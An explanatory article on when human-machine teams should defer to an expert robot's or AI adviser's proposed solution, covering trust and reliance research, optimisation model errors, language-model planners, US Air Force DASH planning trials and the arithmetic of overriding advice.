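# Deference to expert robots in human-machine teams: when to trust a machine's proposed solution

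## Expert robots, teams and what deference means

Deference to expert robots means adopting a machine's proposed solution because the machine proposed it, instead of using one's own judgement. An expert robot is a machine, with or without a body, that someone presents to a team as better at the task than its members. It might propose a work schedule or a diagnosis, which the team can accept, change or reject. The subject belongs mainly to human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, and draws on robotics and the psychology of advice.

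On a hospital labour ward, the resource nurse decides which nurse looks after each patient and which room each patient goes into. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, put 24 doctors and nurses into that role in a detailed simulation. While they worked, a small humanoid robot called Nao interrupted with spoken recommendations about staffing and rooms. Participants had to press accept or reject, and could do so only after the robot had finished speaking. In half of the sessions, the advice was good and came from a program that had learned from more than 3,000 decisions by seven resource nurses. In the other half, the researchers reversed the program so that it recommended the actions it ranked lowest, such as moving a new patient into an occupied room. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of advice they were getting.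 Each participant also did the job with a computer that gave the same sort of advice in the same synthetic voice.

### The proposer and the decider

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The advisor recommends a solution, and the judge weighs the recommendation and has all the decision authority, meaning the right to settle which solution people carry out. The roles do not depend on rank, since a junior colleague can advise a senior one. A robot advisor has no decision authority, but its recommendations can still shape most of what happens.

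In the usual experiment, the judge answers alone, sees the advice, then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of people deciding with AI advice, and 20 of them used this order. In the labour-ward experiment, participants heard the proposal and responded without first answering alone, so nobody knows what they would have done without the proposal. This affects almost any conclusion about deference. Experimenters also usually give the judge's role to one person, while a real team may divide it among several.

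### Trust, reliance and deference

This research repeatedly uses the definition from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See insist on separating this attitude from the act of reliance, here pressing the accept button, because so much can come between them. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available.

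Trust and deference are only loosely related. In an experiment with a software adviser, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers on a trust scale and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which means the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. A survey showing that staff have high trust in a planning robot is therefore rather weak evidence of whether they will follow its next plan.

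Deference is narrower than reliance. Suppose one nurse checks the robot's assignment against the state of the ward, finds it sound and accepts it. Another accepts the same assignment without checking it, trusting that the robot is usually right. Both rely on the robot, but only the second defers to it, and a log of button presses would not show the difference. Deferring may be right when someone has no time to check and has good reason to think the machine is better at the task.

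### Right or wrong, followed or not

A proposal can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes. The counts below are from the labour-ward experiment, with the physical robot first and the computer second.

| | Person follows | Person does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct reliance: 188 and 176 | Under-reliance: 20 and 27 |
| **Machine wrong** | Over-reliance: 26 and 21 | Correct rejection: 178 and 193 |

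The participants turned down roughly one in ten of the robot's good proposals and accepted about one in eight of its bad ones. That is a respectable record, but some of the bad proposals were impossible to carry out, such as those that used an occupied room, and a professional can easily spot that. A schedule only somewhat worse than the best one would have been a harder test.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the two kinds of error *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of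 disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The harm from disuse is harder to see, because lost production doesn't lead to an inquiry. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so the operator is not always at fault.

Misuse and disuse usually describe a habit, whereas the four outcomes describe single cases, so a good habit can still produce cases of over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues consider a machine whose errors are random, with no pattern that a person could detect. If the machine does better on average than the person, the best policy is to follow it every time. Each time the person follows a wrong answer, it counts as over-reliance, although no one could have avoided the error without giving up more correct answers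 elsewhere.

### Levels of automation

The design of a machine determines how much a person must do to follow it. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes the standard ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

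The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for deference. A distracted supervisor who does nothing has in effect rejected the plan at level 5 but accepted it at level 6. Two systems that offer identical schedules to identical teams could therefore record very different rates of "reliance". Gombolay and colleagues place advisers like the ones they built, which make suggestions that a human supervisor accepts or modifies, at levels 4 to 6.

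Cummings also reports the criticism that such scales focus on dividing functions between human and computer and barely describe how the two work on a problem together. For example, a planner who takes the robot's schedule, moves two shifts and asks for a new version does not fit neatly on any one level. The scale is still useful for describing what a given system does by default.

### With a body and without

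Some experimenters put a physical machine in the room, and others use software that shows its answer on a screen. Both can propose the same solution. On the simulated ward, the robot and the computer used the same learned program, and the robot added a physical presence and gestures.

Earlier experiments, which Gombolay and colleagues summarise, suggested that a robot's physical presence makes people more compliant. Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2011 that participants were more willing to go along with unusual requests from a robot in the room than from one on video. In 2014 Leyzberg and colleagues had a robot give strategy advice on puzzles resembling Sudoku, and participants complied more often when the robot was physically present. But the robots in these studies mostly gave good advice, and their listeners were novices, so the results don't show whether a robot's presence also makes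 people more likely to follow bad advice. More worryingly, every participant in a mock building fire that Robinette and colleagues staged in 2016 followed a guide robot, even down unsafe routes.

The ward experiment gave experienced staff both good and bad advice, and found no significant difference between the robot and the computer. Participants accepted 12.7% of the robot's bad proposals and 9.8% of the computer's. They rejected 9.6% of the robot's good proposals and 13.3% of the computer's. With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

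Gombolay and colleagues go further and argue that the robot's body helped when the quality of advice changed halfway through. Participants still in a run of bad advice from the computer accepted 4 of 60 bad proposals, while those who had just had good advice accepted 9 of 51. For the robot, the counts were 5 of 52 and 7 of 49. The evidence for this is weak, because the p-value of 0.036 for the computer's increase is one-sided, and the two-sided test the researchers use for their main comparisons would give about 0.07. The test also treats every button press as independent, though the same few people made many of them. It is safer to conclude that a body made no clear difference to these professionals, which is useful to know given the results with novices.

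### Measuring how far people follow

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a site manager expects a job to take 40 hours, the planning robot estimates 60, and the manager settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.25, because the manager moved a quarter of the way toward the robot's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same. It also doesn't show whether changing the estimate was a good idea. If the job takes 62 hours, the manager should have moved much further, and if it takes 38, he should have kept his first estimate, but the score is 0.25 in both cases.

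For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of rates. Their starting point is that a person's first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the person and the machine agreed at the outset, because nobody can tell there whom the person was relying on. The disagreements that remain give two fractions:

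- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

Suppose a planner makes 50 yes-or-no decisions and disagrees with the machine on 20 of them. The machine is right in 12 of these, and she switches to its answer in 9, so her relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. She is right in the other 8 and keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 0.5. She is therefore correct in 13 of the 20 disputes, compared with 12 if she had always followed the machine and 8 if she never had. She did slightly better than always following it because she could sometimes tell good advice from bad. Both rates are needed to show this, since someone who always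 follows the machine scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

Neither rate counts agreements, so both miss a team that accepts a bad plan because it matches the team's own first idea. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a software classifier as adviser. Without explanations from the software, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers interpreted this as a good ability to resist wrong advice but severe under-reliance on the software. However, people switched to the software's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they were right (about 28% of cases) as when it was right and they were wrong (29.6%), which looks more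 like a general reluctance to switch than a talent for spotting errors. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

The design also makes the reluctance more understandable. The classifier was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose 16 test reviews on which half of its advice was wrong, and they gave participants no performance figures.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

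The hotel-review result suggests that people do not always trust machines too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect information against it. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is accurate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the term "algorithm aversion" to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and list overestimating one's own ability and distrusting a machine after seeing it err among the likely causes of under-reliance. In other experiments, however, people have preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's.

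Recent figures point in the opposite direction from the hotel reviews. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with software in which participants overrode incorrect advice in only 40.0% of cases, and in 37.7% when the advice came with an explanation, a difference well within chance. Wrong advice therefore prevailed about three times in five, compared with about one time in eight on the simulated labour ward.

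These percentages depend on how visible the machine's errors are and on what the person already knows about the task, so they do not average out to a single human tendency. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies recruited novices, often crowd workers doing tasks outside their own expertise. The doctors and nurses on the simulated ward, by contrast, knew the work well enough to recognise a bad assignment.

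## What a robot's optimal solution is optimal for

Staff on the simulated ward could reject an impossible room assignment because they could see that the room was occupied. A schedule that a machine presents as "optimal" is harder to question. "Optimal" means only that no other schedule is better within a mathematical description of the job, which may leave out the fact that a room is occupied.

Engineers call this description a *model*. It lists the tasks, the workers who can do them and the time each task takes. The *objective* is the quantity the planner tries to minimise or maximise. In scheduling it is often the *makespan*, the time from the start of the first task to the end of the last. *Constraints* are rules that every plan must obey, such as that nobody drills a panel before the sealant has dried. A plan that obeys all of them is *feasible*. The planner searches through possible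 plans, ranks the feasible ones it finds by the objective, and proposes the best, sometimes with a few runners-up. This procedure is *optimisation*, and a plan is optimal if no other feasible plan in the model scores better.

### Three tasks and two workers

Suppose a human and a robot have three tasks to share. Task A takes the human 4 hours and the robot 6, B takes the human 5 and the robot 3, and C takes either of them 3. They can work at the same time and in any order, but each does one task at a time. The objective is to finish as early as possible. The tasks can be divided in only eight ways, so a planner can check them all.

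| Human does | Robot does | Finish, according to the model | Finish, if only the human can do C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 6 hours | Impossible |
| A and C | B | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| B and C | A | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| A and B | C | 9 hours | Impossible |
| B | A and C | 9 hours | Impossible |
| C | A and B | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| All three | Nothing | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Nothing | All three | 12 hours | Impossible |

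The planner proposes the 6-hour plan. But suppose C means threading a cable through a gap too narrow for the robot's gripper, and nobody has put that into the model. The 6-hour plan then fails, and the best plan that works takes 7 hours. The solver, the program that searches for plans, made no mistake, because the 6-hour plan was optimal for the model it was given.

The delay depends on how soon somebody notices that the robot is stuck. If it gets stuck as soon as it starts C at hour 3, and somebody notices right away, the human can finish A at hour 4, take over C and still be done at hour 7. If the robot fumbles with the cable until hour 6 before anyone notices, the human finishes at hour 9.

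Correcting the model is easy once someone knows what is wrong. *A Human-Centered Dynamic Scheduling Architecture for Collaborative Application* (2021) describes a planner that gives each worker a weight for each task, with a very high weight marking the worker as unsuitable. In the example, entering 1,000 hours for the robot on C would make the solver choose the 7-hour plan.

### Near-optimal, and how near

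Checking every plan soon becomes impractical. Twenty tasks and two workers already allow more than a million ways to share out the work, before anyone has decided on the order. Many scheduling problems are *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the computing time growing out of control as the problem gets bigger. Planners therefore often settle for a plan that is *near-optimal*. The *optimality gap* measures how near, here for an objective that should be small:

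optimality gap = (value of the plan − best value) ÷ best value × 100%

In the uncorrected three-task model, the 7-hour plan has a gap of (7 − 6) ÷ 6, or about 17%. A supervisor who insisted on giving C to the human would seem to be wasting an hour, though her plan was the best that could be carried out.

Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah (2018), in *Fast Scheduling of Robot Teams Performing Tasks with Temporospatial Constraints*, describe a scheduler called Tercio, which plans factory work for teams of people and robots. Tercio is software, though it can direct physical robots. Its user enters the tasks, the waiting times and deadlines between them, where on the floor each one happens and how far apart workers must stay. The user also lists which tasks each worker can do and how long they take. Tercio then works in a loop:

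1. A commercial solver allocates the tasks. It tries to keep down both the workload of the busiest worker and the total hours worked, and in the published tests the busiest worker's load counted double.
2. Tercio adjusts the time limits to suit the allocation. If a task may take 5 to 15 minutes but the chosen robot needs at least 10, the range becomes 10 to 15.
3. A sequencing program runs through the work in simulated time and starts whichever available task has the earliest deadline, provided that a check finds no clash over deadlines, workers or floor space.
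4. If the schedule finishes within a limit that the user has set, such as an eight-hour shift, Tercio stops. Otherwise it rules out that allocation and returns to step 1.

Only the allocation step optimises, and it optimises a stand-in for the finishing time. The sequencing program accepts any order that satisfies the constraints. These shortcuts make Tercio fast. The original version, which Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah (2013) presented in *Fast Scheduling of Multi-Robot Teams with Temporospatial Constraints*, scheduled 500 tasks for 10 workers in under 20 seconds on average. The later version handled about 1,000 subtasks for 100 workers in roughly two minutes on a laptop.

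The claim that Tercio is near-optimal is based on tests with randomly generated problems. Tercio's median gap from the optimum was below 10% at every problem size for which the researchers could compute the optimum, but almost half of the schedules could still have been worse than that. The comparison stopped at 42 tasks, so the gap is unknown for the very large problems on which Tercio's speed is most useful. Tercio can also fail to find a schedule when one exists, and it did so more often on the most tightly constrained problems.

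Some methods offer guarantees, which are stronger evidence than a good test record. An exact solver tracks a limit that no plan in the model can beat, so it can stop with proof that its plan is within, say, 0.1% of the optimum. An approximation algorithm has a proven limit on how bad its answer can be, and *An Approximation Algorithm for a Task Allocation, Sequencing and Scheduling Problem* (2019) develops one for teams of robots and human operators. These guarantees apply only to the problem as modeled, so even a plan proven optimal would not have helped the robot with the cable.

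### Five ways for the proposal to be wrong

**The objective is wrong.** The 6-hour plan is best for someone who wants the job done early. A manager who mainly wants to free the human for other work should give all three tasks to the robot and wait 12 hours. Gombolay and colleagues faced a subtler version of this problem when they demonstrated Tercio on aircraft assembly. Small positioning errors can leave gaps or overlaps where two robots do adjacent work, so the researchers added a penalty for splitting such work between robots. They also penalised changing assignments between one schedule and the next, because workers may struggle to follow a plan that keeps changing. Both penalties can make the schedule longer. The people running the factory must judge how much extra time the penalties are worth, and a solver cannot check that judgement.

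**A constraint is missing.** Task C had this problem. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on errors in optimisation programs written by language models, gives an example from stock planning. The stock at the end of each period should equal the previous stock, plus what comes in, minus what customers take. If the program leaves out that rule, a plan can use goods that were never supplied, and the solver may return one that is unrealistically cheap. A more thorough search makes this more likely, because the plans the missing rule would have excluded often look cheapest. In the three-task example, four of the eight plans were impossible, and one of those four ranked first.

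Software often catches an optimisation model that is so strict that no plan satisfies it. The solver reports that the problem has no solution, and *ORPilot* (2026), a tool in which a language model writes the optimisation model, responds by asking for a revision. If the optimisation model is too permissive, the solver returns a plan and labels it optimal, so this check does not catch the mistake.

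An unnecessary constraint can also go unnoticed. *TACIT* (2026) includes this error among the faults in its 38 test scenarios, alongside missing constraints, badly weighted objectives and missing constants. If the robot could thread the cable but someone had reserved C for the human, the team would finish in 7 hours instead of 6. The plan would still work, so nobody would have a reason to look for a faster one.

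The people who do the work are likely to have the missing information. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, point out that workers often use implicit knowledge and past experience that would take a long time to translate for a machine. This is a good reason to let workers change a proposal, though their changes help only when they know something relevant that the model lacks.

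**The data are stale.** Suppose the robot's gripper has worn and B now takes it 5 hours instead of 3. The plan that was meant to take 6 hours now takes 8, an hour longer than the plan that gives A and C to the human. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a scheduler that treats the human's time on each task as uncertain and re-estimates it over repeated rounds of work. Such updates correct numbers already in the model, so they would not reveal a cable that nobody had mentioned.

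Other changes reach the planner only if somebody reports them. In one Tercio demonstration, two physical robots were simulating drilling on a mock fuselage when a worker asked for time to inspect the left half. The researchers entered the request as a reservation of floor space, and Tercio rescheduled the robots' remaining work around it. Without that entry, the old schedule would still have looked optimal.

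**The search stopped early.** A planner that accepts any plan fitting into an eight-hour shift could give B and C to the human and A to the robot, finishing in 8 hours. That plan is feasible but takes a third longer than the model's best, and a team that sees only the finished schedule can't tell that a shorter one exists. Sometimes a search that stops early produces no plan, which the team will notice. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gave two conventional planning programs up to 300 seconds for each of 48 difficult block-stacking problems. One solved 22 and the other 13. The language model GPT-5.2 solved all 48, in about 102 seconds on average.

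**Language models can now plan, but their plans are not guaranteed to be optimal.** Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set 360 new planning tasks and checked every plan with separate software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Such results make language models attractive as planners, but the test accepted any plan that reached the goal, however long. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method in which a language model alone generates a plan and guarantees that it is optimal.

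Without a guarantee, the quality of solutions can vary widely. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, asked thirteen language models to write schedules without a solver or other tools. GPT-5.5 did best, producing feasible schedules for 55.9% of 1,132 problems. On a smaller set in plain wording, its feasible schedules had a median gap of 4.3% from the best known result, but a few were so bad that the mean gap was 747.1%. A proposal is therefore hard to judge from the model's track record, because a very bad schedule can follow a run of good ones. When Sharma and Sharma rephrased the same problems and reordered the constraints, GPT-5.5's share of feasible schedules on the smaller set fell from 84.0% to 61.5%.

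A language model can also describe the problem formally and leave the search to a solver. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) tested this with a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B. When the model wrote schedules directly, 23.7% were feasible, with a median gap of 395.8%. When it wrote a formal description for a solver instead, 55.3% were feasible and the median gap was zero. The improvement is very large, although the two medians may cover different problems, since only feasible schedules have a gap. A solver is still only a partial remedy, because nearly half of the attempts produced no feasible schedule.

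### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has been testing planning software in a series of Las Vegas trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools are software advisers with no robot body. In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon for a given target. According to Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley writes that the software was as accurate as people, and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

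Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software had generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff had produced three in about 16 minutes. That is a 400-fold difference in speed, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor but did not account for cloud. The software had left out a constraint, and that kind of omission is easy to overlook in an otherwise sensible plan.

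His remark is compatible with Henley's claim about accuracy, since human plans can fail too. But the eight seconds cover only generating the plans. If a tool offers 300 options for a problem and 70% are valid, its users still have to find the 90 that aren't.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the tools had to propose whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a release by Henley dated 5 January 2026, reports that the software produced them in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's proposals were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the humans.

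This comparison sets the best machine against typical human output. Seven teams took part, and Henley gives no validity figures for the other tools. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Choosing the top scorer afterwards also tends to make it look better than it is, because luck helps decide which tool comes first.

The conditions were also hard on the people. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put operators under time pressure and given them problems outside their normal training. People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents, but the winning tool's developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance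 into a form their software could use. Even so, 49 percentage points is a big difference. Hurried people facing an unfamiliar problem might well have done better with the best tool's plans than with their own. The result is much weaker evidence about experienced staff planning a familiar operation.

The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, the factor in Claude's example from DASH 2. Staff added its effects by hand, announcing events such as a closed airfield or a delay, a practice known as "white carding". The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tool would choose the right sensor on a cloudy day. It also does not measure how good the valid plans were, since a valid plan can still be far from the best one. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

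The trials have continued in 2026, with less published detail about quality. In May, an experiment called MASH linked three kinds of tool: one identified possible actions against a target, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last built the full plan. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and completed five or six with the software's help. The article gives no validity rate, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). A validity rate would be especially useful because errors can build up along a chain of tools. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

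Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the 8 September 2026 release on the latest DASH round, includes no figures for speed or validity. In it, Ohlund describes a move toward ambiguous problems in which operators must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Software can still rank the options, but only after someone has decided how much an aircraft, an hour or a missed target should count.

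## When following the robot gives the better decision

A team often can't tell whether a particular proposal is sound. But if it knows how often the machine and its own members are right, it can work out whether following the machine is more likely to give the right decision. The calculation is simplest for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a load is safe for a crane to lift. Suppose a supervisor judges this correctly 70% of the time and a robot 90%, and each decides without seeing the other's answer. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the robot is just as accurate on the loads she misjudges as on the rest.

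### What a disagreement tells the team

When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The robot is right and the supervisor wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the loads, and she is right and the robot wrong on 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. They therefore disagree on 34% of the loads, and the robot is right in 27 ÷ 34, or 79%, of those disagreements.

If she always follows the robot, she is right 90% of the time. Let *a* be the share of its wrong answers that she overrides and *b* the share of its right answers that she overrides, counting only disagreements. Then:

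her accuracy = 0.90 + 0.07*a* − 0.27*b*

Overriding beats always following the robot only if her rate of overriding wrong advice, *a*, is more than about 3.9 times (0.27 ÷ 0.07) her rate of overriding right advice, *b*. If she overrides 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, her accuracy rises to 91.5%. If she instead overrides 20% of the right ones, her accuracy falls to 88.8%, which is worse than always following the robot.

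For a person who is right with probability *h* and a robot that is right with probability *r*, the general rule is:

required ratio = *r*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *r*)]

This is the robot's odds of being right divided by the person's. The table keeps the supervisor at 70% and varies the robot.

| Robot's accuracy | Robot right in disagreements | Required ratio | Most that perfect overriding could add |
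|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1.0 | 21 points |
| 80% | 63% | 1.7 | 14 points |
| 90% | 79% | 3.9 | 7 points |
| 95% | 89% | 8.1 | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 98% | 42 | 0.7 points |

As the robot improves, the required ratio rises steeply and the possible reward shrinks. A supervisor who improves decisions when working with the 80% robot can easily make them worse with the 99% robot, even if she is just as good at her job.

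People don't always come close to these ratios. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants were only 1.02 times as likely to override the classifier's wrong advice as its right advice. Given the classifier's usual accuracy of 86% and their own of 55.5%, they would have needed a ratio of about 4.9.

The staff on the simulated labour ward were much more discerning, with a ratio of about 9 for the physical robot. Because they gave no first answers, this ratio covers all proposals, not only disagreements, and the required ratio becomes *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). For a robot that is right 90% of the time, the required ratio is also 9, so even these professionals would only have broken even.

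### Shared errors, costs and private knowledge

The assumption that errors are independent is often false. Suppose the supervisor and the robot both learned from the same faulty manual, so that both are wrong on 7% of loads instead of 3%. Their separate accuracies stay at 70% and 90%. She is right and the robot is wrong in only 3% of decisions now, while the robot is right and she is wrong in 23%, so the required ratio doubles to 7.7. Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time, down from 95% with independent errors.

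The same reasoning explains why a somewhat weaker partner can be worth having if it makes different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases by people and AI software. Mixed groups diagnosed more accurately than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

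The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that stopping a safe lift loses one hour, while lifting an unsafe load loses fifty. The robot calls a load safe and the supervisor calls it unsafe. If half of all loads are unsafe, and the robot and the supervisor are each as accurate on safe loads as on unsafe ones, there is a 21% chance that she is right. Going ahead then loses about 10 hours on average and stopping loses 0.8, so she should stop the lift even though she is probably wrong. But if only one load in twenty is unsafe, the chance that she is right falls to 1.3%. Going ahead then loses 0.7 hours on average and stopping loses 1, so she should let the robot continue.

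Her 70% is also an average, and she may know something about this particular load that the robot's model leaves out, as with the cable in the narrow gap. If safe and unsafe are equally likely beforehand, the robot's answer is 90% likely to be right, so she should override it only if her own, independent information makes the opposite answer more than 90% likely. Seeing a frayed strap may well meet that threshold, but a feeling that the plan looks odd probably doesn't. Her confidence also has to match how often she is right. If she feels 95% sure in such cases but is right in only 70% of them, she should follow the robot.

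A check can settle a disagreement, but it takes time. Suppose a wrong decision wastes 60 minutes and a check always finds the right answer. When the supervisor disagrees with the 90% robot, a check saves 0.21 × 60, or about 12 minutes, on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. With the 99% robot, the limit is about 1.4 minutes. These figures leave out the time the supervisor spends forming a first opinion, which she needs in order to know that she disagrees.

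### Teams against their better member

A human-machine team shows *complementarity* when it does better than either the person or the machine would alone. A supervisor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 88.8% with the robot's help has improved greatly but still falls short of this standard, because the robot alone would have reached 90%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has for several years been the standard reference on how often human-AI teams outperform the better of the two working alone. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and reports results as Hedges' g, which measures a difference between averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed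 both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two tasks in this collection, both with a software adviser and the same design, illustrate the split. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people only 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

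Some of the difference arises because the people identifying birds didn't need to be as good at telling right advice from wrong. If errors were independent, the people judging reviews needed to override wrong advice 2.2 times as readily as right advice to beat the AI. To beat their own 81%, the people identifying birds needed to adopt right advice only 1.6 times as readily as wrong advice. They did far better than that, reaching 90% when choosing perfectly between their own answer and the AI's would have given them about 95%. This fits the explanation that skill at the task makes people better at judging advice.

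The average of −0.23 describes how experimenters combined people and AI in those years, and it shouldn't be used to predict how any one team will perform. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. Results also varied widely between experiments, and were significantly better when people created something open-ended than when they chose from a fixed list.

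Some teams in newer experiments have met the standard. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied nine teams of experienced quiz players who competed with the help of software agents. On questions a team answered together, it committed to an answer, saw the answers of two agents, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the right one would have given 77.6%, which is still less than the teams achieved.

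The conditions favoured teamwork, because the question writers had aimed at the known weaknesses of both people and AI. Much of the gain also came from cases where the players had no answer or little confidence in one. These made up about half of all cases, and in them the players took an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, since they had hardly any reasons of their own to weigh against it. When their first answer was right, they kept it 98.0% of the time. In 5.5% of cases, the team reached a right answer that neither the players nor the agents had offered at first, which a formula for choosing between two answers cannot account for.

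Shared errors hurt the teams, as expected from the arithmetic. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. A stronger agent would be right more often when it disagreed with everyone else on the team, so ignoring it would hurt the team more.

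In more ordinary work, the person's contribution looks smaller. A default judgment is a court's ruling when the defendant hasn't responded, and many concern unpaid debts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check whether such cases met seven legal requirements. Randomly chosen students got a software assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the evidence for it. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%.

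The assistant clearly helped the students. It is less certain that they improved on the assistant, because the one-point difference was not statistically significant. On one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did, the assistant alone scored 93% and the assisted students 91%. Still, keeping a person involved did little harm here, because the students and the assistant were close in accuracy, at 88% and 93%. Under the rule, if their errors were independent, a student needed to override wrong advice only about 1.7 times as readily as right advice.

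Overall accuracy can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Eighteen of the cases that the students reviewed broke the rule against asking for too much. Students without the assistant caught 61% of these, and students with it caught 94%. Overall accuracy on the requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, because the assisted students were slightly more likely to reject valid requests. For the person who owes the money, missing an excessive claim is worse than rejecting a valid one. The gap between 61% and 94% is only six cases, so it may not be as large elsewhere.

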